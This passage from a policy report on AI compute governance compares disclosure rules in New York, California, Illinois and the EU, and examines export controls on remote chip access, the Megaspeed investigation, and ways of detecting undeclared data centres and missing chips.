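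The same limit appears in the earlier example of the Irish-owned cluster. If the Singapore developer is large enough and operates its model in New York, it must name its Chinese parent in its statement. But the Irish company, its shareholders, the cloud firm and the bank have no duty to file, and the developer does not have to mention them. An authority therefore has to use other sources to find out who owns the chips.

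### Checks and penalties in New York

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the statements. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the Attorney General announced a separate unit to pursue violations and began hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state has budgeted $10.4 million to put the Act into effect, covering both staff and computer systems, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*.

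The department's guidance directs large developers to register by 1 January and to send each quarterly risk summary within 30 days of the quarter's end, according to the National Law Review. The department does not appear to have issued formal regulations as of late November 2026, but it has considerable room to do so. Under section 1428, a statement must contain all the information the office requires, and section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT might therefore be able to ask developers which clusters they train on and who operates them without a new law, although a developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act.

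The Act does not specify how DIGIT should verify a list of owners. It contains no power to inspect a data centre or demand a shareholder register, so officials would need to rely on powers under other laws. The Act does require DIGIT to publish the names of developers that have filed. This should quickly expose a missing statement, since few companies are large enough to owe one, but a shareholder missing from a filed statement is far harder to notice.

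DIGIT can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that fails to file a statement or fails to correct a false one. It can also collect any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, which is 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a developer that has only just reached $500 million.

The wording does not make clear when the penalty for a false statement begins. Suppose a developer leaves out an 8 per cent shareholder, DIGIT discovers the omission after two years, and the developer corrects the statement 30 days later. The developer owes about $760,000 if the penalty runs from the day of the false filing, but $30,000 if it runs only from the day someone points out the error. Under the second reading, concealment carries almost no penalty until the authority discovers it.

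The Attorney General can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Earlier versions of the bill set these amounts at $10 million and $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own safety framework or makes certain false statements. The ban on false statements applies to those about catastrophic risk and the safety framework, so it doesn't clearly cover a lie about shareholders. The Attorney General could argue that a disclosure statement with a missing owner is not a compliant document. Section 1428 gives that argument some support, because it makes the daily penalty additional to any other.

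Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Attorney General's penalties apply only to large ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how enforcement would work for unregistered large developers. The law bans operating without a statement, but the section provides only for money penalties and does not say that DIGIT may shut a model down.

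RAISE Act 2.0 would go much further. Developers would pay up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeated violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A senior officer would have to certify the filings, which would give prosecutors a person to hold responsible. State-licensed examiners would assess companies' safety practices, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

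The bill would also let DIGIT limit the compute that a developer uses for training and for automated AI research. StateScoop quotes a supporter who worries that development may outpace safety measures. To enforce such a limit, DIGIT would need to know which clusters a developer uses and how much computation they have done, so the legislature would have to require the compute reports that the present Act leaves out.

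### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that it uses the same thresholds as New York's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and large developers must also send the office summaries of risk from internal use. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

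According to LexBlog, SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, so California does not collect a list of shareholders. SB 53 also does not require companies to report the size or location of a cluster. It does protect whistleblowers, which may indirectly help the authorities learn about both ownership and clusters. Employees may know things that no outside observer can see, and one who knows that a risk summary is false can tell the authorities with less fear of dismissal.

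Illinois's SB 315 applies from the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. The audit requirement, which begins in 2028, gives an outside party access to a company's records, whereas New York and California rely mostly on what developers send them. However, an auditor checking compliance with a safety framework has no particular reason to count chips and may accept the developer's own figure for training compute. To use the audits to verify compute, Illinois would have to add that check to the auditor's task.

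### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach it in about 15 days under the same assumptions as before. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk across the Union. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve compute for such a run in advance, so the notification can fall due before training is complete.

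The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as a systemic risk once it learns that the model exists. The Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered.

Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This duty also applies below 10²⁵ operations, except for some open-source models without systemic risk. The documentation includes the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. These figures offer a modest check on each other, though a provider that falsified them all consistently would pass. For example, a provider might claim a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, on H100s that each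 draw 1,400 watts including the site's overheads. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run should consume about 4.4 gigawatt-hours with 8-bit numbers, or 8.8 with 16-bit ones. If the provider reported 20 gigawatt-hours, the AI Office would have good reason to ask questions.

The duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market were given two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines apply to intentional and negligent breaches, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

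The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, compared with $365,000 for a year without a disclosure statement in New York. Whether these maximum fines deter anyone also depends on the gain from concealment and the chance of detection. The European duties cover the amount of compute but reveal little about who controls it, because the provider does not have to tell the Commission who owns the chips or who else may use them.

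### The regimes compared

The table leaves out proposals and covers only what each regime requires about compute and ownership, along with the checks and penalties.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Compute | Ownership | Who checks | Maximum cost of a false or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Holders of large clusters and developers, to the Commerce Department | Existence, location and capacity of clusters | Who held a cluster and the model weights | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
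| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to DIGIT | Nothing | Holders of 5% of a private developer, or 50% of a listed one | DIGIT, with no set method | $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement; $1 million, then $3 million, for other listed failures |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | Nothing about clusters in California | Nothing in California | State officials; in Illinois also independent auditors from 2028 | $1 million per violation in California |
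| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, to the Commission | Notice above 10²⁵ operations; training compute, time and energy on request | Nothing about the chips | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

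## Tracing control through company records, chip sales and customer checks

None of the disclosure laws requires anyone to name the party that controls a cluster, so investigators have to work it out from records that companies keep for other reasons. In the earlier example of the Irish-owned cluster, investigators could not have identified the developer in Singapore from shareholder records alone.

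### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | That a company exists, its office, usually its directors, sometimes its shareholders | At the next company up, often in another country |
| Beneficial-ownership register | Whom the company has named as its ultimate owners | At exempt companies, small stakes and false entries |
| Sales and shipping records | Which chips a seller sent to which buyer | At a resale or a false label |
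| Bank records | Which account paid | At an account held by a front company |
| Cloud customer file | Who signed the contract, who pays and for how much capacity | At the customer's own customers |
| On-site end-use check | Which chips were in the building that day | At remote users, and at the next day |

Registrars have traditionally accepted what companies send them without checking it, and some ask for little. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, doesn't collect the names of shareholders.

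Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to fill this gap, but the American one now covers very little. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small and medium-sized companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, well over 99 per cent of the total. Companies formed abroad still have to file if they register to do business in a US state, but they don't have to name American owners. A foreign investor can therefore set up a Delaware company to buy chips without appearing in FinCEN's register.

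European registers still cover domestic companies, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to them on privacy grounds. The usual threshold is 25 per cent, so an entry for the Irish company would include the stakes of 48 and 30 per cent but omit the 18 per cent held by the second company on the Entity List.

Chip sales are easier to trace because so few firms make the chips. But Nvidia's invoices may name only a server assembler, so tracing a chip to its final buyer requires the records of every reseller in between. Bank records are harder to falsify than shipping labels, since the bank keeps its own copy and has a legal duty to identify the account holder. They are also harder to obtain, because investigators usually need a legal order and, for a foreign account, another government's help.

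The cloud firm's file comes closest to showing who controls the compute, because it identifies the tenant. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have carried out for decades, are also meant to identify who owns or controls the tenant. A good file would have identified the Singapore developer and its Chinese parent, but probably not a customer to whom the developer had promised 30,000 of its chips.

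In an end-use check, officials visit a site to see whether goods are where the buyer promised. If officials count 5,000 chips in Singapore, they have proved that those chips are not in China, but a Chinese company might still be using all of them over the internet. Officials need the host government's consent to visit, and the owner can move the chips afterwards, though location checks on the chips themselves might cover the time between visits.

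### Anonymous companies and false labels

Most of these records depend on someone asking the right person for proof of identity. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how often that happens in a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that form companies for clients in over 180 countries. International standards require such firms to establish who the client is. In 48 per cent of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

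The researchers also varied the emails at random. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to ask for documents, even when the email mentioned penalties. An offer to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to ask. The penalty result fits the view that penalties deter little when nobody expects to be caught, although the experiment did not measure whether the firms expected to be caught.

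Someone who wants an anonymous company needs only one careless firm. If 22 per cent of the firms that reply ask for no documents, and their replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five will ask for none is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71 per cent. The figures are more than a decade old, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. They still suggest that a chip seller or cloud firm shouldn't take a certificate of incorporation as proof of who its customer is.

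Shipping papers can be just as misleading. In December 2025 the US Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege members of the network bought chips through intermediaries, claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, Sandkyan, and the export papers misdescribed the goods.

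An auditor who compared the invoice, the label and the export declaration might have found that they agreed, because people in the same scheme had produced them. But the Texas company received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China, which is hard to reconcile with an American end customer. One record from an independent party is therefore more useful than several from the party under suspicion. So is a tip from an insider, and some governments pay awards for such tips.

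The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, involving goods worth billions of dollars. Because these are only the cases that investigators found, they don't show how many shipments with equally tidy paperwork went undetected.

### The remote-access rule

Renting chips abroad was much simpler than moving them physically, as the Gatekeeper network had to do. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to companies with an ultimate parent in China, including subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it was unclear whether a Chinese company could rent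 time on chips that someone else had lawfully bought. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so the public can comment only after it is in force. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as based in one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

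Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, as calculated earlier, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, are enough, according to the National Law Review. By the earlier rule of thumb of 1,400 watts per H100, the 758 H100s would draw only about 1 megawatt, whereas guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

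The threshold is also low by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 193 days for 10²⁵ operations and more than five years for 10²⁶. The rule will therefore affect many customers who are nowhere near building a frontier model, and someone has to check each of them. But the low threshold makes evasion laborious, because a company that wanted 10,000 H100s would have to split them into at least 14 unlinked portions to keep each one below it.

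The 12 million TPP limit applies to covered companies' access, not to the size of the data centre. It covers access at a single site or across several "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system and may be connected only digitally.

An older control from 2023 can apply below the threshold. It requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now interprets this phrase to include a company that remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's compute. The table applies both controls to one Chinese-owned customer that rents H100s outside the United States.

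| Data centre | Rented by the customer | Share of capacity | New control | 2023 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 400 chips | 250 chips, 4.0 million TPP | 62.5% | No | Yes |
| One site, 10,000 chips | 700 chips, 11.1 million TPP | 7% | No | No |
| One site, 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips, 15.8 million TPP | 10% | Yes | No |
| Two linked sites, 5,000 chips each | 400 chips at each, 12.7 million TPP in all | 8% | Yes | No |
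| Two unlinked sites, 5,000 chips each | 400 chips at each, 6.3 million TPP per site | 8% | No | No |

The last two cases differ only in the connection between the sites. If the customer trained one model across two supposedly separate sites, it might well have linked them, but neither operator would necessarily know.

### Customers' customers and red flags

Checking where the ultimate parent is headquartered catches the Singapore developer that the shareholding tests missed in the earlier example. The developer has a Chinese parent and receives 40,000 H100s, which total 633 million TPP, about 53 times the threshold. The rule also covers indirect access. If a company with no Chinese owner rents the chips and trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, the rule treats the access as being for the Chinese company.

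To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller must get information about the data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight point out that control counts as well as ownership, so a minority shareholder with most of the votes could matter.

A data centre that cannot or will not provide enough information raises a red flag. The seller then counts as knowing about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The bureau doesn't have to prove what the chips were for if it can prove that the seller shipped them after a question went unanswered. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that an agreement should treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation.

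Sellers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a data centre starts to serve covered companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Data centres that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duty applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

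These checks give the authority a trail of documents where it previously had none, but their accuracy depends on the customer's original answer. The seller relies on the data centre, which relies on a customer that may be a shell company of the kind Findley and his colleagues could order by email. If that customer gives a false answer, the data centre and the seller pass it on, but investigators can question each party that signed it.

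The Bureau of Industry and Security has used the same approach for sales to China itself. Its January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 makes checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of a licence.

The new control does not cover two kinds of use. One is computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The other is any use of a data centre inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese-owned company can apparently rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, while the same contract in Malaysia would need a licence.

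### Five added countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. Holland & Knight also describe a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved parties.

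In the five countries, buyers with an American ultimate parent don't need a licence if the supplier sends the bureau a report by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This is a third-party report, because the bureau learns about the buyer from the seller. If an American cloud firm later claimed to have 20,000 H100s in Malaysia and sellers had reported 35,000, the bureau would know to ask about the other 15,000. The reports don't identify tenants, so they are much more useful for checking the size of a cluster than for finding out who controls it.

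### The dispute over legal authority

It is uncertain how much of the rule would survive in court. The bureau's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it the power to regulate this. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by November. According to WilmerHale, the bureau apparently thought it needed a new statute.

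The bureau now argues that it is regulating the chips, and that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer (in-country)", which the law already covers. This argument seems strongest for new shipments, where a seller clearly exports something. It is weakest for an operator abroad that replaces one tenant with another while the chips stay in their racks.

The bureau maintains that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 control always covered customers who remotely use most of a data centre, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not explicitly mention computing services. A company that rented most of a data centre to a Chinese customer in 2024 must now decide whether to report something it may have had good reason to think was legal.

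The government was also divided. According to the bureau's announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Data centre operators may reasonably wonder how vigorously the bureau will enforce a rule other departments wrote.

### Workloads split across accounts

A customer can also try to stay below a threshold by dividing one job among several accounts. Suppose a Chinese-owned developer wants 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP. It sets up three shell companies with addresses outside China, and each rents at most 667 chips, or 10.6 million TPP. The provider would add the accounts together if it knew who was behind them, but each customer file lists a different company and looks complete.

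A study for the 2026 conference of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, concluded that detecting such split workloads is probably feasible. During training, the chips have to exchange updates to the model's weights, so accounts that work on the same model need a channel between them. Without reading any of their data, a provider can look for accounts that start and stop together, exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals or read from the same storage.

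The task is much harder when the accounts are with different companies, because each provider sees only part of the traffic and competitors are reluctant to share customer records. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the signal further. Even a clear match shows only that several accounts worked together, so investigators still have to find out who directed them.

### Megaspeed in date order

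The American investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a rare public example of how these records can be used together. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023 and had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department later listed "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Company registers can often show this kind of link because many keep former names.

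In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice said that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for possible chip diversion found suspicious activity, which they did not specify. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales matter because a buyer can get chips through a reseller without appearing as Nvidia's customer. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) expects suppliers to demand more documents from resellers as a result.

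In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to. That month, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the departments have not said when.

Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed was the quickest sanction in the case, because a supplier can refuse without a hearing or proof. However, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article critical of the department in a conservative outlet. McGuire also asked whether the refusal covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.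 The joint statement resolves neither point. A sales ban that applies by company name can miss subsidiaries, a problem the suspended Affiliates Rule would address for listed companies.

RedState also reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Singapore asked for American help in tracing server shipments and received little. If that is right, neither country's investigators had a complete record of where the servers went, although both wanted one.

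On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It will refuse licences for exports to them by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It did not claim that any diversion had taken place.

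Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export restrictions. The joint statement announced no charges against the company, and the reports on its listing a week later mention none. According to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the other six listed companies, and it calls the listing a mistake and denies ever diverting restricted chips.

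Even after a long inquiry, it is not entirely clear who owns Megaspeed. Fakti names Swiftdata, another of the listed companies, as the owner. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) describes the former chief executive as the controlling shareholder. Both could be true if that person holds the shares through Swiftdata, and a beneficial-ownership register should show whether they do.

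The next table lists the question each step could answer. The departments have not published the sales records or the site check results, so outsiders do not know the answers.

| Date | Record or step | Question it could answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce's own monitoring | Is there anything to investigate? | Unknown |
| May 2025 | Nvidia's sales records | How many chips did the company buy, and through whom? | 4 to 17 months from the start of the inquiry |
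| June 2025 | Site check and interview | Which chips were there, and how did the manager explain their use? | At most two months from the records request |
| Not published | Criminal investigation | Did anyone break the law? | Still open in November 2026 |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List decision | Is further supply too risky? | About 17 months from the site check |

None of these steps alone would identify the chips' remote users. Investigators would need Megaspeed's customer files to do that, and the public account does not reveal whether they obtained them.

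In terms of the four steps of detection, Commerce found something suspicious in 2024 and had linked a name to it by May 2025 at the latest, but there was still no proof of a crime in November 2026. Commerce was still able to sanction Megaspeed through the Entity List, because a listing requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a company poses a risk. Listing the company took far longer than collecting the records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision lay with Commerce. If so, better registers or faster answers from Nvidia would have done little to speed up the listing. At the earlier figure of 146 days per run, a company with 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations in the 17 months between a site check and a sanction.

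## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

In the Megaspeed case, investigators had a company name and suppliers they could ask for records. With an undeclared cluster, they may have neither. An authority can search for the building that houses the cluster, or count the chips that leave the factory and try to trace any that are unaccounted for. Searching for buildings works well for the largest sites but badly for small ones. Tracking chips works for sites of any size, as long as someone updates the records when owners resell or move their chips.

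### What makes a data centre visible

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands beside the building or on its roof. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how conspicuous this equipment is at different sizes.

By one estimate, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers next to a small building stands out in a satellite image.

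A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that are also used at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and, for cooling, needs only a type of air-conditioning unit found in 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

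Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centres draw roughly constant power, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts, so a constant load of 10 megawatts narrows the search without showing that a site does AI work. A constant load of 100 kilowatts is unremarkable. The authority also needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a site whose owner generates all its power does not appear in that company's records.

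| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | Similar-looking sites | Data centres worldwide above this power | Operations in 146 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Heavy industry | Fewer than above 10 MW | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 335–1,325 | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Roughly 1,300–30,000 | 10²⁵ |
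| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 | 10²⁴ |

The last column assumes 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, as in the earlier examples. The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1,000 watts per H100. At the 1,400 watts used earlier, 10 megawatts would supply only about 7,000 H100s.

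A data centre can be large enough to reach some legal thresholds and still be hard to find, because it could be mistaken for a supermarket from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five months, and the US remote-access rule starts at 758 H100s.

### How good the evidence is

The 10-megawatt limit is based largely on Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

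Four sites are a very small sample, and a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. In their view, it shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest site someone could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may well do better than public research.

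These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. An owner could put 10,000 chips in one corner of a large factory, where a cooling tower looks normal, and generate the power on site, so that neither satellite images nor electricity records would reveal them. Owners with the most to hide have the most reason to do this, so a detection rate measured on ordinary data centres probably overstates their chance of being detected.

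Documents and employees can help to reveal undeclared sites. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, and it looked only for large sites. Employees can also report a hidden site, but a smaller site has fewer employees who could do so. Vibration and noise sensors can help to confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby. Internet traffic is a weak clue because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

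### Data centres under the sea

A state might also try to hide a cluster from satellites by putting it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether this would work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts of power and 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each. The pod that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew only 0.24 megawatts.

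Power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater data centre, since submarine cables already carry much larger loads and the sea is cold. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A technician on land can replug a cable or clean an optical connector, but the operator of an underwater cluster would need many spare chips and connections, or would have to keep raising pods to the surface.

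An undersea cluster would be hard to detect once running. In most coastal waters, the current would spread the heat until the warming at the surface was smaller than natural variation. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the transformers, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms produce a similar hum. Construction is easier to notice because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required, and outsiders can follow commercial ships by their transponders.

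Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced state could hide a data centre at sea but probably wouldn't. A mine or an ordinary industrial building would be cheaper, and technicians could walk in. Their conclusion is little reassurance about hidden sites in general, because it rests partly on how much easier it is to hide a data centre on land.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

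An authority that can't find a building may still notice that chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough version of this calculation from Epoch AI's ownership data. Manufacturers have produced 20.2 million chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million.

About 1.12 million of the remaining chips belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper gives its figures in chips, but they match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents and are probably in that unit.

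A limit of a million chips is loose, because a million H100s working together at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. The limit is also a small difference between two large estimates, so if the estimate of total production were 5 per cent too low, another million chips would be uncounted.

Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't establish where it is. The sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million of the 20.2 million, so a well-known company could have an undeclared site filled with chips that it bought openly. To catch this, an authority would have to compare the number of chips each company bought with the number it can account for. Suppose sellers report that a company bought 120,000 H100s, and inspectors count 95,000 at its declared sites. The company has documents showing that it resold 10,000 and scrapped 3,000. That leaves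 12,000 missing, and the authority can ask the company where they are. Those 12,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

Such accounts are feasible because few companies take part in chip production. TSMC also dominates the packaging of AI chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The authority can therefore check one company's figures against another's. If a chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers have shipped 6.6 million stacks for it, a packaging plant that reports only a million finished chips has to explain the other 600,000 stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If the authority tracks every new chip from the factory onward, it only has to search for chips made before tracking began.

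Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips for similar reasons. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and chips are closer to the AI activity that the rules are meant to govern. They also expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres work as one, which would make searching for buildings particularly difficult. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s could together do the work of one site of 10,000 if the connections between them were good enough, and each would be too small for a satellite to pick out.

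Chip accounts are vulnerable to resale. The Gatekeeper network's false labels and export papers would have produced records that looked in order but listed chips in the wrong country. Scher and Thiergart accept that their approach depends on preventing smuggling, and they would also monitor data centres. They argue that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but only where a government lets them in. The alternative is to check a chip's location remotely.

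### Location checks by signal delay

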